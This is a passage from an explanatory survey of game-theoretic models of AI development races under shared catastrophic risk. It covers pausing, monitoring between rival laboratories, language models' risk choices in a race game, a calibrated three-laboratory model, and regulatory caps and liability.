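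In this game, as in Polborn's, moving faster improves a player's odds but adds danger. But the danger falls only on a player who wins or ties, so a player who stays behind runs no risk, however reckless the opponent is. When the maximum risk is 90 percent and the opponent always plays unsafe, a player who plays safe once and unsafe from then on stays half a step behind and expects 16.6 points. Matching the opponent from the start would give that player 6.8.

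People in the experiment tended to copy unsafe opponents even though they could have escaped the risk by losing. Losing gives no such protection in a race with a shared catastrophe, so the tendency to copy might be stronger there, unless fear of a common disaster makes people more careful.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game and compared their choices with 340 of the human records. In the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

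People and Claude Opus 5 differed more than their averages show. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. People's sequences included all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fit one of two, both beginning with a safe choice by each player. The model almost always chose the unsafe option when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high, which was much closer to the theoretical prediction than people's play was.

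This does not mean such models would be better at reaching a good equilibrium with a rival. Each model played against a copy of itself, so its opponent tended to behave as it did. This removed much of the strategic uncertainty that kept the large human groups from coordinating. The experiments did not test how a cautious model would fare against a reckless one.

It is also unclear how accurately the models reasoned about the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. Telling it the consequences of each choice in advance raised its share of unsafe choices from 52 to 61 percent, although the game had not changed.

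Instructions had a much larger effect. Telling a model to act as a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human players' own attitudes to risk had not predicted how they played. A language model's behaviour in these races may therefore depend more on its instructions than on the game's incentives.

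Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano made them 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model showed the steady decline in caution that the weakest-link experiments might suggest. But one player's recklessness did not endanger the others in these races either, and adding players changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the number of players.

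## Races that unfold over time

Polborn's players choose once and simultaneously, so one player's restraint cannot influence its rivals' choices. In a longer race, a rival may see restraint and copy it, or see a breach and respond to it. This can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending largely on how quickly each side learns what the other has done.

### Stopping for good

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask why firms with that preference might still fail to stop. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A catastrophe wipes out all later profits, and the danger of one ends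 once both firms have stopped.

A firm whose rival stays at its current level wants to stop once the hazard rate reaches the proportional gain from continuing. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither ever goes past the level at which two tied firms would meet this condition.

Both firms stop at that point because a lead is no longer worth the risk. If one stops, the other gains nothing by continuing, so either firm can end the race and its danger by stopping. If both continue, each does even worse than it would by continuing alone, because its rival's progress reduces its profits.

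The matching comparison gives the lowest level at which players can settle in Polborn's model, but the highest level here. If North and South could watch each other, and neither could restart after stopping, they would never pass 1.35. Their equilibrium at 2, which carries a 20 percent risk, would disappear because it exists only if neither state can make the other stop by stopping first.

There is also a lower bound on how far the race goes, which is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival never advanced. The last firm to stop has a rival that is level with it or behind, and in this model, the further behind the rival is, the less the firm gains by advancing. Its incentive to advance is therefore weakest when the rival has not advanced at all.

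The firms never stop at the same level between the two bounds, since either would gain by going a little further once the other had stopped. They either both stop at the upper bound or stop at different levels below it.

### A worked contest

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm at technology level t earns e^(βt) times its share of the market. The difference form of the contest, with decisiveness k, sets that share. The hazard rate at level t is λ₀e^(κt), so it starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ. When the firms are level, a small advance raises profit by a proportion β + k/2, half of k because each firm starts with half the market. Setting this equal to the hazard rate gives the upper bound:

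(1/κ) log[(β + k/2) / λ₀].

With β = 0.3, k = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the bound is log(4)/0.4, or about 3.5. The lower bound, where the rival is still at zero, is about 1.9. The table also shows the probability of a catastrophe before the firms reach these levels, which is not in the paper but follows from summing the hazard as they advance.

| | Level | Risk of catastrophe on the way |
|---|---|---|
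| Both bounds if the firms always split the market evenly (k = 0) | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound, k = 1 | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound, k = 1 | 3.5 | 78% |

A bounded race can evidently still be very dangerous. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for these values, one firm has the role of stopping first, and both firms go to the upper bound. They accept such risks partly because they lose only profits in a catastrophe, whereas the players in Polborn's model also value being alive.

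In the same equilibrium, the firms stop at different levels when k is above about 1.8. The firm that stops first gives up market share, but this leaves the other with a large lead and less reason to extend it, so the danger ends sooner.

Making the technology safer at the start does not help much here, because the summed hazard at the upper bound, (β + k/2 − λ₀)/κ, rises as λ₀ falls. Halving λ₀ to 0.1 raises the upper bound from 3.5 to 5.2 and the risk there from 78 to 83 percent. Slowing the growth of the hazard also raises the risk there. Both effects are versions of the earlier result that players under the difference form can more than offset a safety improvement.

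If the hazard rate is constant, neither side of the comparison changes while the firms are level, so the upper bound is zero if the rate is at least β + k/2 and infinite otherwise.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when development does. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard stay at its peak after both firms have stopped. Stopping then avoids only further increases in the hazard, so a firm compares its proportional gain with κλ/(r + λ), where λ is the current hazard rate and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. That fraction never exceeds κ. In the example, κ is 0.4 and the gain is 0.8, so the theorem no longer sets a limit. Perfect observation is therefore a much weaker safeguard against a technology that stays dangerous after development stops.

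### When news of a stop travels slowly

Now suppose that when one firm stops, its rival learns of this only after a random delay. Until then the rival keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped loses ground and remains in danger.

Fudenberg and Koh work out an example in which each unit of progress raises a firm's own profit at rate g and lowers its rival's at rate c. The hazard rate λ is constant and greater than g, so both firms would like to stop together immediately. Suppose g = 0.5, c = 0.25, λ = 1 and r = 0.1, with time in years and current profit of 1 a year. Stopping together is then worth 10 to each firm, and racing forever is worth about 1.2. Stopping alone is worth 0.74 if the rival never finds out.

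With such a large gap between 10 and 1.2, even a poor chance of being followed justifies stopping first. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news arrives at a rate no higher than

rg / (λ − g + c),

which is 1/15 here, or an average delay of 15 years. At that rate there is only about a 6 percent chance that the rival notices before a catastrophe. A higher λ lowers the required rate, so firms find it easier to stop when the technology is more dangerous. Impatience raises it, because the reward for stopping comes later.

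If news travels faster than this, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping, though perhaps not immediately. Each firm would rather stop second, since the one that stops second keeps whatever lead it builds before the news reaches it. They are therefore in a war of attrition, in which both lose by waiting but each hopes the other will stop first.

The waiting cannot last long when detection is fast, because the lead a firm gains by holding out shrinks in proportion to the detection delay, while the loss from each further week of racing stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is very fast, the firms overshoot the upper bound by an expected distance at most roughly proportional to the average delay. In this example, their general proof applies only to average delays of less than about three weeks, so it does not bound the overshoot for slower monitoring.

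### Doubts about a rival

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, no matter what the rival sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy type". Let p be the probability each firm assigns to the other being rational. The other numbers are the same as in the last example.

Rational firms can stop together at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. If they agree to stop together, each is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. If one stops first, its rival might be crazy or might learn of the stop too late. The table, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, shows how much trust the firms need at different speeds of detection.

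| Average delay | Every equilibrium ends in ruin if p is below | Racing forever stops being an equilibrium if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 15 months | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 5.2% | 5.2% |

When trust lies between the two thresholds, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria, and the firms face the same problem of expectations as North and South.

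Faster detection does not always help. Suppose p is 8 percent. With an average delay of four years, rational firms can stop together, because waiting years for confirmation would be too dangerous. With a delay of two years, the risk of waiting is low enough to tempt both firms, so the agreement to stop together breaks down, and neither trusts the other enough to stop first. Ruin is then certain. At six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and rational firms can avoid ruin again.

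These levels of trust look low compared with the 55 percent that North and South needed. The firms here are close to a catastrophe that racing will almost surely cause, so they give up little by stopping, whereas North and South faced a risk of at most 20 percent.

Above the second threshold, Fudenberg and Koh also put an upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever by mistake. With a two-year delay and p at 50 percent, the bound is 4.4 percent. But it applies only when both firms are rational. Even if each firm has a 90 percent chance of being rational, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one is not, and in this model a single firm that never stops is enough to destroy both.

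### Pausing and starting again

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh took up the idea that month in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A laboratory that stops can usually restart, and in the paper firms can change speed whenever they like.

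Full speed is 1, a pause is speed 0, and the safe limit rises at speed v, which is less than 1. To *pace* is to advance along the limit at speed v. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a pause does not end the danger while the leading technology is above the limit, but it lets the limit catch up.

When the hazard above the limit is a constant λ, the comparison is short. If both firms pace, their profits grow at rate v(g − c), and each firm's prospects are worth 1/[r − v(g − c)] times its current profit. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate g − c but may end at any moment, and the value is 1/[r + λ − (g − c)]. Pacing is better for both if

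λ ≥ (1 − v)(g − c).

Below this threshold, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by going at full speed.

A second threshold determines whether racing can be an equilibrium. If a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races slows to speed v for a moment, it avoids the hazard λ but gives up growth in its own profit at rate (1 − v)g, so it gains by slowing down if λ is above (1 − v)g. This threshold is higher than the first because a firm that slows down alone doesn't get the benefit of a slower rival.

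For illustration, let g = 0.3, c = 0.2 and r = 0.15 a year. These values are not from the paper.

| Yearly hazard above the safe limit | Safety at half of full speed | Safety at 80% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Below 5% | Below 2% |
| Racing and pacing both possible | 5% to 15% | 2% to 6% |
| Pacing, but not constant racing | Above 15% | Above 6% |

In the equilibria in the table, firms respond only to the current state of the race. If they can also respond to past conduct, they can sustain pacing in the middle range by threatening to race forever if any firm breaks away. The threat is believable in that range because a firm does best to race when its rival races.

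Faster safety research lowers both thresholds because it reduces a racing firm's advantage over one that paces. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Greater patience favours pacing if the hazard grows with distance above the limit, because a patient firm cares more about the dangerous later part of the race. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the thresholds.

However, even very fast safety research may not rule out racing. Suppose the hazard is zero at the limit and rises linearly above it. If safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing firms move above the limit so slowly that they add little danger for a long time. With the illustrative values, racing remains an equilibrium at every safety speed below 1 if the yearly hazard rises by less than 1.5 percentage points for each year of full-speed progress above the limit.

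The outcome also depends on where the firms start. When v is 0.5 and the constant hazard is 10 percent a year, two equally advanced firms above the safe limit will pause for safety to catch up only if that takes no more than about 3.2 years. If they are further ahead of safety, they race on forever, even in the equilibrium that would otherwise have kept them at the limit. By waiting they would give up too much growth, and the danger would continue throughout the pause.

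The firms also do not always prefer the safest arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in part of the middle range, both firms can earn more by taking turns making risky advances than by pacing. The illustrative case with a 10 percent hazard meets their conditions. Firms that cooperate may therefore accept some danger and share the profits from it instead of avoiding it.

### Hidden progress and empty threats

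In the last part of the paper, a firm's new technology stays secret for a fixed time before the firm deploys it, and only deployed technology earns profits or creates risk. A rival cannot respond to progress it does not see, so a firm that secretly goes to full speed builds up a lead during this lag. It keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing when it finds out.

Pacing can survive more secrecy when the hazard is higher. With the illustrative values and safety at half speed, a hazard of 6 percent a year allows a lag of about one year, while 10 percent allows nearly six. Above 15 percent, any lag is tolerable, because racing is too dangerous for a firm even if its rival never responds. Below 5 percent, permanent pacing is impossible even without secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the lag, which would matter most when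 pacing is only slightly better than racing.

In their model, more danger always makes pacing easier to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies monitored pauses in AI development, finds an exception. In its main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 2.3 percent with cooperation through a 36-month pause and 80 percent with racing from the start of the pause. If a rival breaks the agreement early, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter a breach.

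Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race survivable, and the leader's threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the scenario's basic cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If a race instead carries a 28 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader's threat is believable from the first day, but avoiding the race is also worth less. The agreement can then hold only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

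The two models differ on the effect of danger because they involve different deterrents. Above the upper threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms need no threat to deter them because breaking away alone is already too risky. In the monitored pause, a side can still gain by breaking away unless the other side responds, but the danger that should discourage a race also discourages that response.

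### When someone will go first anyway

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* deals with the end of a race, when two players are both able to deploy an artificial general intelligence. Let V be the value of a safe system to the player that deploys it, q the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it and C the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the winner takes everything, the player that goes first expects

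qV − (1 − q)C − I,

and the other expects

−(1 − q)C.

The catastrophe term is the same in both and cancels out, so going first is better whenever V is above I/q.

When q = 0.8, C = 200 and I = 10, each player prefers going first to going second if V exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worth more than nothing only if V exceeds 62.5. In the range between these values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", a player rushes to deploy a system that it would rather nobody deployed. Doubling C to 400 raises the second threshold to 112.5 but leaves the first at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone.

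Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that does not strike can expect to survive. Waiting then avoids the losses from a failed attack, so a side facing larger losses would need a larger prize before striking.

The algebra is right, but the result rests on comparing going first with going second. It leaves out the possibility that neither player goes. Suppose a player thinks that, if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability w, and that otherwise nobody will. Going first is then worthwhile only if

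qV − I > (1 − w)(1 − q)C.

The catastrophe stops affecting a player's choice only when w is 1. With V = 40, in the middle of the suicide region, a player should deploy if it thinks its rival is at least 45 percent likely to do so. Raising C to 400 raises that threshold to 72.5 percent. A bigger catastrophe therefore restrains players as long as they think their rival might also wait. Tan's reply to the prospect of coordination in the RAND model is that governments there choose whether to start a race, whereas his players are already in one. That is a fair description of w near 1, but it assumes something about the rival that doesn't follow from the catastrophe being shared.

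Polborn's model contains both situations. A player with tighter restrictions than its rival can loosen them to the rival's level without adding any risk, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out of that decision, as it does in Tan's model. Loosening them beyond the rival's level does add risk. Tan's model has no equivalent of this second step, because a single deployment creates all the risk.

When a player believes that it is more careful than its rival, the catastrophe term affects its choice again, perversely by encouraging it to go first. If its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, going first lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, which is worth 20 when C is 200. That is more than the deployment cost of 10, so the player would go first even if the technology were worthless to it. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium". It grows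 with C, so the players who most fear a catastrophe may be the most eager to deploy, and both players rush if each believes that it is the more careful one.

Tan expects monitoring to have opposite effects early and late in the race. If a leader can see early on that its rival is years from a working system, w is close to zero, and the leader can wait until deployment is worthwhile for its own sake. Near the end, a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

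### When a laggard gambles

Stafford and colleagues model how a laggard falls behind or might catch up, which Tan does not. In their model, two states' knowledge of a technology improves at random from level 1 to level 3. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version up to its own level. A version at the limit of the state's knowledge carries the full risk of disaster, while one a level below carries a partial risk. A state at level 3 can deploy safely and is sure to succeed if it gets the first attempt. Each state's payoff is −1 for disaster, 0 for winning and −e for losing, where e is the enmity between them.

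Suppose two states are tied at level 2. If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of −e/2. If one deploys the weaker version, it accepts the partial risk for a chance of ending the race now. Deploying early is better if enmity, multiplied by the chance that one attempt ends the race, is more than twice the partial risk. Below that threshold, the states can wait for a safe technology and face no risk.

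A laggard still at level 1 gambles only at higher enmity than tied states do, because it knows only the weaker version, which for it carries the full risk. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the partial risk is 1 percent and the full risk is 11 percent. If one attempt with the weaker version has a 13 percent chance of ending the race, tied states begin to gamble when enmity passes 0.15. The laggard does so only above roughly 0.85, by a calculation not in the paper. Each of its attempts has an 11 percent chance of destroying both states and a 2 percent chance of victory, so gambling makes sense only if it regards defeat as nearly as bad as disaster.

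Between bitter enemies, the risk falls if the laggard catches up, contrary to the usual view that close races are the most dangerous. The laggard gambles when it is behind, but once it catches up it can deploy something equally powerful more safely. At moderate enmity, the laggard waits instead, and the risk rises if it catches up. A desperate laggard also gives the leader a reason to hurry, because winning early prevents the laggard's next attempt. This motive resembles the saviour premium, except that here the leader's technology really is safer.

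Safety research can raise the overall risk in the same model. In another example, with enmity at 0.3, states tied at level 2 choose the weaker version if the full risk is above about 20 percent, and neither state deploys while one is ahead. If the full risk is below about 17 percent, both states deploy their strongest version at every stage. In a race that starts with one state ahead, cutting the full risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall risk from about 4 to about 17 percent. Further cuts would lower the overall risk, because both states would already be deploying their strongest version at every stage.

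Stafford and colleagues look only at the safest equilibrium in each case, so the risks they report are best cases. In their model, either state can win from any position, and neither gets so far ahead that the other gives up. If that could happen, they expect corner-cutting to be worst around the point where the laggard is about to drop out.

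## A calibrated race between three AI laboratories

Most of these models use numbers only to illustrate a mechanism, but Gan fits his model to one group's scenario of how very advanced AI might arrive. Three laboratories race, and their equilibrium is interior because each goes slower than it could. This restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe only slightly, from 81 percent if all three went at full speed to 75 percent.

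### The choice and the danger

The race covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when an AI can fully automate the software engineering behind AI research and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and divides the rest between customers and research that makes its models more capable. The share that goes to capability research, at most 95 percent, represents looseness. Each laboratory chooses this share once and keeps to it.

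Computing power doubles every six months, but a laboratory must quadruple the amount it uses for research to double its research speed. Better models also speed up research. A laboratory with a 50 percent research share finishes in 18 months. One with a 25 percent share still takes only 22.1 months, because it reaches the later stages when computing power is more plentiful.

The catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, which ruins every laboratory, whichever one causes it. Some of the hazard comes from having a model in use and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger model and depends on how far capability advances, not how long the advance takes. At a 50 percent research share, each source contributes half the cumulative hazard. Three quarters of that total falls in the second half of the capability gain, which takes only the last three months.

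Safety research makes all later models less dangerous, halving both kinds of hazard about every eight months. Slowing down gives this research more time, but also exposes everyone to each model for longer. Gan calls the net effect the *value of a month*, which is the amount by which cumulative hazard falls when a laboratory arrives a month later. At a 50 percent research share, the extra safety knowledge removes 0.108 of cumulative hazard and the longer exposure adds 0.026. Calculated from the unrounded figures, the value of a month is about 0.0825, or 8.25 percent in Gan's units. It is lower at smaller research shares, because slower laboratories reach the dangerous stages with more safety knowledge and have less hazard left to remove.

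### When a laboratory stops speeding up

The laboratories compete for a commercial prize worth three times what each would be worth without it, so π is 3 in Polborn's terms. The difference form of the contest sets each laboratory's chance of winning, with arrival dates in place of looseness. With Gan's value of 0.075 per month for the decisiveness k, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5 and raises its chance of beating two evenly matched rivals from 33 to 55 percent.

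Suppose that all three have the same research share and one speeds up slightly. For each month it saves:

1. Its whole expected payoff arrives a month sooner. At a discount rate r of 3 percent a year, this is worth 0.25 percent.
2. Its chance of winning rises by about 1.67 percentage points. Since the prize is worth 3, this adds 0.05 to the value of surviving, which was 1 + 3/3 = 2. The gain is 2.5 percent, which is the gain elasticity A with k in place of α.
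3. The chance that everyone survives falls by a third of the value of a month, because each laboratory produces a third of the industry's hazard.

The laboratory stops speeding up when a third of the value of a month equals 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 percent. Multiplying by three gives 8.25 percent. For N laboratories, the condition is

value of a month = r + (N − 1)r + (N − 1)kπ / (N + π).

With three laboratories, the terms on the right are 0.25 percent from discounting, 0.50 percent from each laboratory counting only 1/N of the hazard that its own speed adds, and 7.5 percent from the contest. Gan calls their sum the *hurdle*. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month removes at least this much hazard.

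Now suppose a common rule sets the same research share for every laboratory, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. No laboratory can get ahead, so the contest term disappears, and the chosen share reflects the whole industry's hazard. The hurdle is then r, or 0.25 percent. A racing laboratory demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month of delay as the common rule requires.

### What the laboratories do

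| | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Contest twice as decisive | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Doubling k raises the hurdle to about 15.8 percent, which exceeds the value of a month at any research share. The interior equilibrium therefore disappears and research goes to its upper limit, just as a high enough α leads to maximal recklessness in Polborn's model.

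Computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end even a research share of 0.06 percent exceeds all the computing power the laboratory had at the start. The result therefore depends on nearly six years of very fast growth, and on safety research remaining as productive throughout. If both assumptions hold, the common rule makes each laboratory's expected payoff about 3.3 times as high as in the race, even after discounting for the delay. The rule would still not be the best one for society, because it leaves out customers and everyone else whom a catastrophe would harm.

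Racing laboratories also offset part of any improvement in safety research. If that research were 25 percent more productive, the risk at a 50 percent research share would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories would then raise their research share to 61 percent, which would bring the risk back up to 66 percent. This offsets about a quarter of the reduction in risk. In Polborn's model, the players offset the entire reduction when a safety improvement stretches the scale of looseness.

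### From two to five laboratories

Gan's main results split the industry's hazard equally among the laboratories, while his alternative keeps each laboratory's own hazard fixed. The table shows both, with figures for the alternative interpolated from his published results, except at three laboratories:

| Laboratories | Hurdle | Research share | Risk | Research share, fixed hazard each | Risk, fixed hazard each |
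|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | about 34% | about 55% |
| 3 | 8.25% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | about 44% | about 83% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% | about 34% | about 87% |

In the main version, adding a fourth laboratory eliminates the interior equilibrium. In the alternative version, the equilibrium stays interior throughout, and laboratories slow down once there are more than three, but total risk still rises.

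### How much of the risk comes from the contest

Racing carries 69 percentage points more risk than the common rule. Gan finds that if speed no longer affected who wins, the risk from racing would fall from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of this gap.

He then removes the two causes in the opposite order. If each laboratory must first count all the hazard its own research adds, its hurdle falls to 2.75 percent, its research share to 3.1 percent and the risk to 33 percent. Removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65 percent.

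The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that counts only a third of its hazard acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including its gain in the contest. Of the 7.5 points that the contest adds to the hurdle, only 2.5 would remain if laboratories counted all their own hazard. The other 5 arise only when both causes are present, so assigning them to the contest alone is an accounting convention.

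### What Gan assumed

The race's speed and its 75 percent risk are assumptions in the model. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. The group offers the figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and how hard AI will be to align.

Its example also supposes that strict oversight could reduce the risk to around 40 percent. Gan uses this figure to set the productivity of safety research by treating the oversight as a 12-month pause at the start, which is his own interpretation. He then assumes that racing laboratories put 50 percent of their computing power into research, and chooses k to make this an equilibrium. The resulting value, 0.075, is therefore how much the contest must contribute to explain the assumed speed, and isn't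 measured from any market.

Spending figures suggest that 50 percent is plausible but perhaps low. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving its models, which makes the research share about 60 percent. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share was lower.

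The risk would be 79 percent if laboratories in the model raced at a 75 percent research share instead, and 66 percent if they raced at a 25 percent share. But if the 18-month takeoff itself required a share of 75 percent, none of the risks or durations would change.

A more serious problem is that customers pay nothing in this model. A laboratory reserves 45 percent of its computing power for them only because more research would be too dangerous. Real laboratories serve customers for the money, so the model probably overstates how much the fear of catastrophe restrains laboratories. If revenue also restrained them, k would have to be higher to keep them at 50 percent.

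### When no contest fits the assumed speed

If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no value of k makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. The value of a month is proportional to cumulative hazard, so at a 10 percent risk it is only 0.63 percent. Discounting and counting only a third of the hazard already put the hurdle at 0.75 percent, so the laboratories would go beyond 50 percent even if speed did not improve their chances of winning. Only a prize that favoured late arrivals could keep them at 50 percent.

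This means that fear of catastrophe is too weak in this model to explain why laboratories stop at 50 percent. It does not mean that they would be careful with a less dangerous technology, or that the contest would no longer tempt them. The limit is not an extreme case, since Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, though, and he reasonably expects the risk to be higher if one occurs.

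The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, but for a different reason. A 9-month takeoff concentrates the same 75 percent risk in half the time, so each extra month of exposure is more dangerous. The value of a month at a 50 percent research share falls to about 4.6 percent, and a k of about 0.04 would satisfy the equation. But the value of a month now peaks at a 16 percent share and declines beyond it, so a 50 percent share is worse than any nearby share. A laboratory would do better to slow almost to a stop or to speed up to the limit. As with Polborn's ten players, the condition for a small step holds at a point that is not an equilibrium.

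If k stays at 0.075, laboratories facing a 9-month or 12-month takeoff still race, with an equilibrium at 95 percent research and a 77 or 79 percent risk of catastrophe.

Takeoffs this short are within the range of current forecasts. Gan cites median estimates of 9 to 18 months from the AI Futures Project. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), written in November 2026, gives the group's median date for the end of the takeoff as July 2027, which would leave about eight months if the takeoff had not yet begun. ronbodkin's own model assumes that AI is slower to learn which research results matter in practice, and puts the end in February 2029.

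### The same race at 25 percent risk

Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the chance that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. He again chooses k so that three laboratories race at a 50 percent research share:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdle for a racing laboratory | 8.25% | 1.7% |
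| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Research share without the contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Research share if laboratories count all their own hazard | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average over both orders | 65% | 44% |

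A common rule still makes a large difference, but the contest now explains less than half of the gap on average, largely because of the way Gan fits k. Discounting and the uncounted hazard still contribute 0.75 percentage points to the hurdle, so the contest has to contribute only about 0.96 points instead of 7.5. The fitted k therefore falls to just under 0.01, and a one-year head start improves a laboratory's odds by only about 12 percent.

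Customers would not care so much less about which laboratory arrives first just because the technology is less dangerous. If k stayed at 0.075, the hurdle would remain at 8.25 percent, far above the value of a month at any research share. The laboratories would then go to the 95 percent limit, and the risk would be about 29 percent.

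## What regulation changes

An interior equilibrium exists only if the gain elasticity A is no greater than the survival elasticity ε(x) at some level below x̄. Shared discoveries lower A by making a lead less decisive (a lower α), and prize sharing lowers it by making winning worth less (a lower π). Liability also lowers π, because π measures the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and liability increases that loss. A common cap lowers x̄ without changing A.

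### One race under several policies

Take two players with π = 0.1, α = 30 and a risk that rises in a straight line to 50 percent at x̄. Their A is 5/7, and their least risky equilibrium has a 41.7 percent chance of catastrophe. The table applies Polborn's formula for linear risk to several policies:

| Policy | A | Least risky equilibrium | Riskiest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.714 | 41.7% | 50% |
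| Shared discoveries halve α | 0.357 | 26.3% | 50% |
| A tax halves π | 0.366 | 26.8% | 50% |
| Both | 0.183 | 15.5% | 50% |
| Cap where the risk is 45% | 0.714 | 41.7% | 45% |
| Cap where the risk is 30% | 0.714 | 30% | 30% |

The risk is A/(1 + A), so halving α or π does not halve it. Reducing the risk to 5 percent through shared discoveries alone would require α to fall from 30 to about 2.2.

Liability gives the same result as the tax if every player must pay after a catastrophe. A payment equal to the original loss doubles each player's loss from a catastrophe, which halves π.

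In this model, policies that lower A improve the best equilibrium, but only a cap removes the worst one, because maximal recklessness is an equilibrium whatever the value of A.

### A limit for everyone

With π = 0.5 and α = 2, North and South have an equilibrium at every common level from 1.35 to 2. A cap of 1.6 helps even though they could settle at 1.35 without it, because it rules out every equilibrium above 1.6. The highest risk they can end up with falls from 20 to 12.8 percent.

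A cap at or above 1.35 also needs little policing, because a player gains nothing by exceeding it alone. Below 1.35, a player gains by cheating. With a cap of 1, a player that cheated would go to 1.28 and raise its payoff from 1.188 to 1.203, so a fine of about 3 percent of the prize would deter it if cheats were always caught. A cap of 0.5 would cut the risk to 1.25 percent, but the fine would have to be about 19 percent of the prize, or twice that if the authorities caught only half the cheats.

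A loose cap can make states less willing to hold back. Suppose each state chooses between 1.35 and the highest level allowed. Without the cap, it should choose 1.35 if it is at least 55 percent sure that its rival will. With a cap of 1.6, it needs to be 80 percent sure, because it loses only 0.009 by choosing 1.6 if the rival chooses 1.35, but 0.037 by choosing 1.35 if the rival chooses 1.6. If each state were 70 percent sure that the other would choose 1.35, both would hold back without the cap and go up to 1.6 with it. These figures, like those for the fines, are not in Polborn's paper.

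### When one player holds back

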